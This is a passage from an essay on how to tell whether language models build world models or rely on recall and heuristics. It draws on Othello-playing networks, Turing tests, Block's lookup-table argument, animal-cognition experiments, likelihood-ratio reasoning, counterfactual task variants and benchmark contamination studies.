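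The network seems to find legal moves piecemeal as well. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each responded almost perfectly to a group of arrangements permitting the same move. Such neurons in just three layers covered about three quarters of the arrangements. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network had only a "bag" of such rules, but they could not rule out a compact procedure running alongside them.

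Some readers doubted that this was evidence against the network using an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, and if a computer ran them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. The network largely has to work in parallel, because the obvious way of updating the board takes up to 60 steps in sequence and the network has only eight layers. It therefore needs a shortcut, as the corridor networks did.

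The word "heuristic" is also misleading here, because many of these rules help to compute the state of the board. The rules are stronger evidence against the network having learned a single, simple transition function than against it representing a board.

Nanda and colleagues found something closer to a true heuristic. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Simpler cues may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be legal. But editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both methods. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still summarises the process as updating the board and then choosing legal moves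 from it, which fits the first half of a game better than the second.

### Later evidence

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers could also map one model's internal representations onto another's with a simple linear transformation, which suggested that the models had learned similar layouts of the board. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than probing.

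The error rates for two moves in a row are higher, between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. If a model updated an accurate board after its own move, and was as reliable on the second move as on the first, the combined rate should stay below about 0.2 per cent. The models evidently make more errors when they have to continue from their own predictions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a network by seeing how it generalises from a little new information. They invent a task in which the right output depends only on the state, for example by assigning each Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random. They train the network briefly on a few examples, look at its answers for other move lists, and repeat this with many invented tasks. Let φ(x) be the board that move list x leads to, and m(x) the network's answer after the extra training. The two scores are

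R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R is high if the network gives the same answer for different move lists that lead to the same board. D is high if it tends to give different answers for different boards. Both are necessary, since a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R and a D of zero.

The Othello networks showed only a weak tendency to generalise by board. Instead, they tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. The researchers found a similar weakness in a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in unfamiliar solar systems. But when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's, and the law changed with the sample of solar systems.

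This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which show that the network uses a representation of the board when it predicts moves. Vafa and colleagues show that it doesn't readily build on that representation when it learns something else. The extra training in their method changes the network, however, and may favour whichever internal features are easiest to adapt. Even so, networks with better scores also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the state.

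*MetaOthello* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about how general the board representation is. It studies networks that learned more than one version of the rules. Patterns of activity that represented discs in the standard game could also be used to edit the network's internal board in a variant, about as accurately as the variant's own patterns. The network therefore seems to use much the same internal board under both sets of rules.

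These networks learned one small world from up to 20 million examples, and a language model may see far fewer examples of any particular domain. Some evidence also comes from inside larger systems. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites work that found geographical coordinates represented inside language models, and other work showing that these models' apparent world models break down when the structure of a task changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions. Leela's network is a transformer, so the result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but its input is the chessboard rather than text, so the result doesn't show that text prediction teaches a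 transformer to do this.

### What an external test should contrast

The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that calling an AI a next-token predictor confuses two levels of description. People predict what their senses will register next in the same sense that an AI predicts tokens, and we don't take that as a full account of how people think. One can doubt this comparison and still accept that a training task is different from the mechanism it produces. The Othello network, for example, was trained on a single task but apparently finds legal moves in more than one way.

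An experiment that tests whether a system is a text predictor or a modelling system is badly designed, because a system could be both. Researchers should compare ways the system might produce an answer in a particular domain, such as recall, a specific heuristic or a model, and work out in advance what each would get right and wrong.

In Othello, for example, a player with no legal move has to pass, so the opponent moves twice in a row, but the move lists don't mark this. A heuristic that tells whose turn it is by counting odd and even moves will be wrong after a single pass. A system that models the game can work out from the board that the player had no legal move. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that the original network's predicted move was legal in 99.94 per cent of all positions, and in 98.67 per cent of those after a pass. Some squares are legal for both players, so the counting heuristic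 would also sometimes pick a legal move after a pass, by luck. Before treating the 98.67 per cent as evidence that the network models the game, an experimenter would have to run the heuristic on the same positions and see how often its moves were legal.

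## Can outward behaviour settle the question?

The best-known behavioural test of a machine comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting this right after five minutes.

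Turing liked the format because the interrogator could raise almost any subject. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets the answer 105621 after about 30 seconds. The correct sum is 105721, so the reply is slow and wrong, as a person's might be. Turing accepted that the game could be unfair to a machine that did something worth calling thinking, but in a very different way from people. He therefore treated success as informative but didn't claim the same of failure.

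Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 284 people, in rounds of up to five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games. Without the persona, the figure was 36 per cent. For ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns keywords in a message into stock replies, it was 23 per cent. The time limit may matter a good deal. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no limit on the length of the conversation, and only one of their participants misidentified the language model.

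Even a clear pass in a Turing test is weak evidence that a system models the world. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness lacking knowledge that any AI would have. To pass, a system may therefore have to hide what it can work out.

### Block's lookup table

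The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), one that would hold even with better interrogators. He described a machine that could pass any such test of a fixed length without being intelligent at all. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers with ample time and money. They write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the interrogator might type next, and so on to the end of the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they might base them all on what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores these conversations as a branching tree. During the test, it finds the branch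 that matches the conversation so far and types the next line. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies came from the programmers.

Block's imagined machine is an enormous version of the corridor's lookup table. It could reply as sensibly as an intelligent person, so Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

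Block accepted that minds unlike our own could be intelligent. He imagined Martians who behave just as we do but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He excluded only processing that echoes someone else's intelligence. He gave the example of a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

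Block also considered the objection that his machine was impossibly large. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. An experimenter, however, wants to know how an actual system produces its answers, and a machine that could not physically exist isn't a serious rival explanation.

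### The size of the table

Even a table for short prompts is enormous. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every prompt of 20 tokens needs 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

But most of those prompts are gibberish, so the figure is larger than a table would need for ordinary conversation. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time, which allows about 10⁹⁸⁹ different messages. Restricting these mainly to strings of common words still left more than 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for a single turn.

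Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used this difficulty to argue for behavioural tests. He agreed with Block in principle, but asked what passing would show if we accepted a tiny chance of error and assumed some limit on storage.

The argument begins with an examiner who draws k conversations at random from all possible ones and passes the system if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If the system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of passing by luck is below e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 with 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000. Passing is therefore also evidence about conversations that never took place. Storing the answers to a thousand known questions takes little space, but the system has to be ready for at least half of all possible questions, whose number grows exponentially with length.

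Shieber then calculated the longest conversation a table could cover. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five per word, so there are about 2ᵇ plausible conversations of b bits. He put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which limits b to about 670, or around 140 words. Speaking them would take less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to only about 800 words.

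Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, added that a store as large as the universe would be useless, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Allowing for the speed of light reduces the limit to about 27 seconds of conversation. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds.

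In practice, these calculations still let us rule out a complete lookup table without examining a system's internal workings. Suppose a system has one terabyte of storage, about 8 × 10¹² bits, and no outside help. There are 2⁶⁰ sequences of sixty moves in the corridor, more than 100,000 times the number of bits. If the system reliably names the right room for sequences drawn at random, it cannot be reading the answers from a complete table.

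But the system might still use heuristics, which need very little storage. Block suggested combining a small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objected that no known list of tricks came close to making this work, and wrote that a chatbot certainly couldn't pass the Turing test. Language models have since passed short versions of the test. Ruling out a complete table doesn't show which combination of recall, heuristics and models they used to pass.

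The inference also depends on random sampling, which informal testers rarely do. They ask questions that occur to them, and the training text often contains similar ones. Shieber notes that an examiner who keeps to topics a program handles well can produce a transcript that looks entirely convincing to outsiders. A published conversation with a chatbot has the same weakness, since readers can't tell how the author chose the questions.

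McDermott's main reply to Block was that programmers needn't write the table by imagining conversations, because a computer might produce it by automatically transforming a program that modelled a human mind. He argued that we would then have no clear reason to deny the table whatever mental states we granted the original program. In the corridor example, someone could run the eight-entry model on every sequence of moves and save the answers. The resulting table doesn't show that many of its entries describe the same situation, so it would be odd to say that it represents the walker's room. Still, anyone who inferred from the answers that a model had produced them would be right.

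### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the time. A commission of experts investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody did. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add them. Neither man heard the other's number, and Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated the sums with the answers known, Hans got 29 right. Pfungst found that Hans was responding to the questioners' movements. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then involuntarily raised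 their heads when the taps reached the right number.

Von Osten had years of genuine successes, but they were poor evidence that his horse could add, because a horse that watched people would have succeeded too. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have helped, so Pfungst needed a situation in which a horse that could add and a horse that watched people would behave differently.

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases, now known as Morgan's canon. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover this by accident and slowly improve, though a visitor might have thought it understood latches.

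Millière and Buckner apply the same approach to language models. They suggest starting from the null hypothesis that a model is only a "Blockhead", the usual name for Block's machine, and looking for evidence against it. They think there is already enough evidence to reject this hypothesis, because language models can recite parts of their training text but can also blend patterns from it into new outputs.

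The canon favours the explanation that relies on a lower faculty, but it isn't evidence for that explanation. It guards against overrating an animal but not against underrating it. It is also hard to apply to machines. In the corridor example, the model is far smaller than the table needed for retrieval from memory, even though retrieval sounds like the lower faculty.

### Tolman's rats

The psychologist Edward Tolman wanted to know whether rats had something like a map of a maze. Many of his contemporaries thought that a rat instead learned a chain of responses, each strengthened by the food at the end. If so, a rat that never found food should learn very little.

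In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. Another never found food and improved only slightly. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. They had evidently learned much of the layout while wandering about, and used it once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

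The result is strong evidence that rats don't learn only from food, but weaker evidence that they form a map of the maze. A rat might have learned which turns led to dead ends, and begun to avoid them when it had a reason to hurry, without representing how the parts of the maze fitted together.

A shortcut is a better test of that, because the rat has to work out a route it has never taken. Tolman and two colleagues published such an experiment in 1946. Rats learned to cross a round table, enter an alley and follow a path with several turns to some food. The researchers then blocked the alley and opened eighteen new paths that fanned out from the table. A rat that had only learned a sequence of turns would have no reason to prefer the path towards the food, and might choose one close to the blocked alley. But 36 per cent of the rats took the path that ended close to where the food had been,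 compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

Tolman made the experiment famous in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), but it has not held up well. The researchers had put a lamp near the food, and critics pointed out that the rats could have headed for the light. Other laboratories that tried similar experiments in the late 1940s did not find the same preference. In 2013, Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko reported that their rats did not take a new shortcut, although they could take one they had used before, which is close to what we would expect if they relied on recall. Rats could still have maps, because a rat may know where the food is and still prefer a path that resembles a familiar one.

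Like the questioner's head in the Clever Hans case, the lamp let a simple rule produce the right answer in the situation that was supposed to make that rule fail.

### Povinelli's objection

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli has argued that many experiments on animal minds can't avoid this problem, however carefully researchers remove the cues. He was disputing the claim that chimpanzees understand what others can see. In experiments published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, as if it knew what its rival could see.

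Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the subordinate might follow a rule such as "avoid food if a dominant animal has been facing it". A chimpanzee can't observe seeing directly, so it has to infer it from something observable, such as the direction of the other animal's face. Whatever it observes could also trigger the action without the inference, so any action that can be explained by an inference about the rival's mind can also be explained without one.

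A sceptic can make the same objection to any claim that a language model has a world model. For any list of prompts and correct answers, the sceptic can describe a rule that connects them. If the system then solves a new problem, the sceptic can extend the rule to cover it.

Povinelli thought a different kind of experiment could do better. Suppose an animal tries on two visors that look equally dark from outside, and finds that it can see through only one of them. It then has to predict what somebody wearing each visor will do. Because it has never watched anyone wearing a visor, it has had no chance to learn a rule about how such people behave, and would have to apply its own experience of seeing to someone else. In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a test of this kind with great apes, using a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Apes that had found it opaque close up expected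 an actor behind it to miss an object being moved, and apes that had found it see-through did not.

A sceptic can find a rule for this result too, perhaps one about barriers that block the ape's own view. But that rule is no longer much simpler than the explanation it was meant to replace. The sceptic also has to propose it before seeing the result, because a rule written afterwards could have been made to fit the opposite result just as easily.

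### How much a pass is worth

All these cases become easier to compare if we stop asking whether behaviour can prove that a system has a model and ask how far a result should change our minds. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Call a system that solves a problem with a world model a modeller, and one that relies on recall a recaller. Then

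odds after the result = odds before × P(result | modeller) / P(result | recaller).

Suppose we begin by thinking a system is equally likely to be a modeller or a recaller. A modeller passes a certain test with probability 0.9, since even a good model can make mistakes. A recaller passes with probability 0.6, because the test resembles familiar material. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a pass raises the probability that the system is a modeller from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. If a recaller passes with probability 0.05 instead, the ratio is 18 and a pass raises the probability to about 95 per cent.

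The modeller does equally well on both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the rival. A high score is therefore uninformative until someone has estimated what recall or a heuristic would have scored. Hans's public performances had a ratio of about 1, because a horse that watched people would have done as well as a horse that could add. A complete version of Block's table has a ratio of 1 on every test it covers, so behaviour on those tests can't provide evidence against it. Shieber's argument instead lowers the starting odds that a system is such a table, by showing that no such machine could exist.

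The starting odds also matter for more ordinary rival explanations. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent credence that a system is a modeller should move to 67 per cent after it passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 18. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore reason correctly from the same result and still disagree.

Seven passes on an easy test, each with a ratio of 1.5, give a combined ratio of about 17, nearly as good as the single harder test, but only if the passes are independent. If all seven problems come from the same well-known puzzle book, a system that recalls answers from the book will pass them all, so the last six passes add almost no evidence.

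### Competence and performance

A failure has to be assessed in the same way. On the test that recallers rarely pass, a modeller fails 10 per cent of the time and a recaller 95 per cent. A failure lowers the probability that the system is a modeller from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent, which looks like strong evidence.

Now suppose the questions come in an awkward format that makes even the modeller fail half the time. The recaller still passes 5 per cent of the time.

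| Test | Modeller passes | Recaller passes | Probability of a modeller after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Problem that defeats recall | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| The same problem in an awkward format | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |

A pass in the awkward format is still almost as strong evidence that the system models the world, because it remains very hard to explain by recall. But a failure now leaves about a one-in-three chance that the system is a modeller, because modellers often fail in this format too.

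Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A person who knows the rules of grammar still makes mistakes when tired. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that people and machines may perform differently on a task because they work under different constraints, and that a fair comparison should give both similar constraints or adapt the task to each.

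Language models face constraints that people don't because of how they receive text. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-3 received "940" as a single token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". This explains much of the trouble such models have with arithmetic on long numbers. A person who had to add numbers split this way would make mistakes too, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't add.

A defender can also misuse the appeal to competence by blaming the format for every failure, just as a sceptic can invent a new rule to explain every success. Here too, the explanation should yield a testable prediction. If the format caused the failure, the system should succeed when the experimenter presents the same problem more clearly. Suppose it fails again, and the two failures are independent. A modeller would fail both versions only 5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.1), and a recaller about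 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is a modeller falls to about 5 per cent.

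## Do altered and invented problems separate modelling from recall?

An experimenter can distinguish modelling from recall with a counterfactual variant, which changes one rule of a familiar task so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the four-room corridor, for example, locking the door between B and C changes the answer for "left, right, right, left, right" from C to B. A system that tracks the walker will give B, while one that recalls the original answer will still give C.

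A wrong answer to the variant doesn't show that the system relied on recall, because an extra rule also makes the problem harder. The experimenter needs an equally difficult control in which the familiar answer is still right, such as one where the door between C and D is locked. The instructions are just as long and there are still five moves to follow, but the walker never tries that door.

| Problem | Answer from a model | Answer from recall |
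|---|---|---|
| All doors open | C | C |
| Door between C and D locked | C | C |
| Door between B and C locked | B | C |

Suppose a system is right on 95 per cent of the original problems, 85 per cent of the controls and 50 per cent of the variants. The extra rule accounts for the fall from 95 to 85. The further fall to 50 needs another explanation. Recall is a good candidate if most of the wrong answers are the familiar ones, because a system that had merely lost track of the walker would sometimes answer A or D as well.

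### A bullet under temporary gravity

One problem from the debate over how well GPT-3 understands imaginary physics suits this method. Someone fires a bullet straight up at 1,500 metres per second. There is no air, and gravity stops T seconds later. The task is to work out where the bullet goes.

While gravity lasts, the bullet's upward velocity and height after t seconds are

v = 1500 − 9.8t

h = 1500t − 4.9t².

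The bullet's velocity reaches zero at its highest point, after about 153 seconds, and its height returns to zero after about 306 seconds. Once gravity stops, nothing changes the bullet's velocity until it hits something. This gives three outcomes.

| When gravity stops | What the bullet is doing | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Before 153 seconds | Rising | It rises for ever at constant speed |
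| Between 153 and 306 seconds | Falling | It falls at constant speed and hits the ground |
| After 306 seconds | Lying on the ground | It has already landed |

A modeller's answers should switch at these two times. The questions for T = 150 and T = 156 look almost the same but have opposite answers, whereas T = 3 and T = 150 have the same answer. Simple rules can't reproduce this pattern. "What goes up must come down" gives the wrong answer for every T below 153, and "Without gravity, a moving object keeps going for ever" gives the right answer only for those values. If an experimenter asks about a single value of T, one of these rules will therefore do as well as a model.

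The experimenter can also move the switches by changing the starting speed, v₀, or the strength of gravity, g, because the switches come at v₀/g and 2v₀/g. A bullet fired at 1,000 metres per second under a gravity of 10 metres per second squared has switches at 100 and 200 seconds, so having encountered the number 153 elsewhere would not help a system. Round numbers also make arithmetic errors less likely to hide a good model.

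In 2023, a user put two versions of the problem to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. When gravity lasted three seconds, the chatbot correctly answered that the bullet would rise for ever, although it at first left out the slight slowing caused by gravity. When gravity lasted five minutes, the chatbot correctly worked out both switching times and concluded, also correctly, that the bullet would still be in the air, 9,000 metres up. But it then gave the downward speed as 14,400 metres per second, ten times too high, and wrongly said that the bullet would keep falling for ever.

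At the correct speed of 1,440 metres per second, the bullet would hit the ground about six seconds later. The wrong speed is only an arithmetic error. The chatbot's failure to account for the ground is more informative, because it had just used the ground to calculate when the bullet would normally land. The rule about moving objects would produce its final answer, but so would a model that no longer included the ground. Testing more values of T might have distinguished between these explanations. The user nevertheless reported that the chatbot had correctly brought the bullet back to Earth, which is a good reason to decide how to mark answers before seeing them.

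### Lists of failures

Critics of early language models usually took a less systematic approach and collected simple questions that the models got wrong. Marcus and Davis (2020) published 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In one, somebody with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues the story with "You are now dead."

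Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled well without recording how many they dropped. Their results show that GPT-3 made certain mistakes, but not how often it would make them on an ordinary set of questions.

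Later models soon passed many of these tests. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked them. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. To check whether OpenAI had added the published GPT-2 prompts by hand, he also tried similar questions, and found no sign that it had.

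Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. When he entered "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". The intended answer was "English", but Americans who grow up speaking English rarely tell each other that they are fluent in it, so "Spanish" is quite a good prediction of what somebody would write. When he asked for the likely first language of a person from Trenton, GPT-3 gave "English".

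Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. The bias can be large. Suppose an unchanged system has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It will fail about 50 of them. If the experimenter repeats only those 50, the system will get about 25 right and will seem to have learned to solve half the problems it failed before.

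Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their own examples through the newer version, including ones that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. The success rate was 50 per cent, up from 45, but with lists this short the rise could easily be chance. The newer version also got wrong a problem that GPT-3 had answered correctly. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, it answered five instead of seven. However, its answers were less bizarre and varied less from run to run.

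None of these comparisons shows much about world models, because nobody had worked out what a system without a world model would score. The failures were evidence that particular versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 lacked reliable models of everyday situations. They were much weaker evidence of a limit on all systems of this kind, as the later successes showed. A later success on a published list is also weak evidence of a world model, since the list may by then be in the training text.

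### Old experiments with small changes

Binz and Schulz (2022) came closer to a controlled test in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They gave GPT-3 twelve classic psychology problems. It answered six correctly and made mistakes that people commonly make on the other six. Since these problems are famous, they and their answers could have been in GPT-3's training text.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a version of Wason's card task, which asks which cards to turn over to test a rule. The cards showed A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule was that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the same cards were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. Both answers fit a strategy of choosing the A and the last card, though they also fit many other strategies.

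Reordering the cards is a good alteration because it doesn't make the problem harder. Their other changes are more difficult to interpret. In a problem about a city where 15 per cent of cabs are blue and 85 per cent are green, they asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, and GPT-3 answered 20 per cent. They also changed a well-known puzzle to state that a bat costs a dollar more than "the bat", and GPT-3 still gave a price for the ball. Some people would probably miss that change. Without people's answers to the altered questions, it's unclear how much of the failure is specific to GPT-3.

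Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the method much more widely, to eleven tasks and four language models. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the particular problem and w is the set of conditions under which it must be solved. A counterfactual variant keeps the general procedure f and changes w. When the task is addition, for example, w includes the number base. Base nine has no digit 9, so a column that adds up to nine or more carries over, and 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81.

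Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base ten and 38.6 per cent in base nine. To check whether it understood base nine, Wu and colleagues also asked it for the next whole number after a given one (in base nine, 30 follows 28). It answered correctly 90 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the drop.

Difficulty is harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues accept that there may be no objective measure of it, and someone could argue that base nine is harder because its sums tend to have more digits. Comparing the unusual bases with one another partly avoids this problem. GPT-4 scored 74.0 per cent in base sixteen, which programmers often use, and only 56.5 per cent in base eleven. Familiarity explains this result better than difficulty does, because base sixteen needs more new digits and is further from base ten, which should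 make it harder.

A test of directions gives even stronger evidence. The models had to give the coordinates of three objects from a description of their relative positions, such as one being north of another. GPT-4 placed all three correctly in 98 per cent of cases. When Wu and colleagues swapped east and west, its accuracy fell to 23 per cent, although it could state the new directions every time. Someone who knew the usual method would only have to reverse one coordinate. Swapping north and south reduced accuracy less, to 71 per cent, perhaps because some programming tools already draw their vertical axis upside down.

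These results don't show that GPT-4 only recited. Its scores were usually well above chance, and models that did better on the ordinary tasks generally did better on the variants too. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4 per cent in base nine, so part of the original failure was one of performance rather than competence. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one system, which agrees with the evidence from inside the Othello networks.

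### Contamination and rewritten school problems

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. It can raise scores even when no one intends to cheat, because developers collect training text from the same web where people publish tests and discuss the answers. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the scores.

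Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a possible sign of recall in results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The language models they tested did worse on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, while human competitors did better. The human scores are a rough control for difficulty and suggest that the 2025 exams weren't harder. The models had probably had more chance to see the 2024 exams. However, different people sat the exams each year, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

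Another approach is to rewrite an old test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions with different names and numbers. The solution method stayed the same, but a remembered answer would usually be wrong. They also made harder versions with two more clauses, and others with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of their 25 models.

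| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The second column of scores is the test for contamination, and its drops are modest, with almost none for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the larger drops pointed to contamination, but a score on only 100 original questions is uncertain by several points. They accept that the drops are not significant under a statistical test, recommended by other researchers, that allows for this uncertainty. So the evidence that these models were recalling GSM8K answers is weak.

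The longer questions also provide little evidence about recall, because a system that models each problem correctly but makes an occasional mistake will do worse when there are more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the smaller models declined too quickly for occasional mistakes to be the explanation, but they didn't measure how much harder each new clause made a question. o1-preview, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, barely declined.

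The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. They probably used a heuristic that turns every number in a question into a step of the calculation. This works on most school problems because their writers rarely include a number that pupils don't need.

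Human readers also expect the details in a question to matter, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Some items are arguably ambiguous. One is about how much more a set of loaves costs than a set of muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reasonable person might leave out the donated ones. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. For example, o1-preview was given today's prices, told that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asked for today's bill, but it worked out last year's.

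### Longer versions of familiar puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* varies the size of a puzzle but keeps its rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Solutions for small towers are common in textbooks, but complete solutions for large ones are much rarer. Recall should therefore fail as the tower grows, while a system that knows the rules and has a method could still solve the puzzle.

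Shojaee and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on this and three other puzzles. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size they solved almost nothing. Around that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference.

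Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of this collapse came from the design of the experiment. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks at most, and the original experiment included larger towers. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents had to cross a river in a boat for three. With six or more pairs the puzzle has no solution, yet the experiment scored the models as failing it. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would solve a tower of 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen credits the AI system Claude Opus with most of the writing and describes the tests as preliminary.

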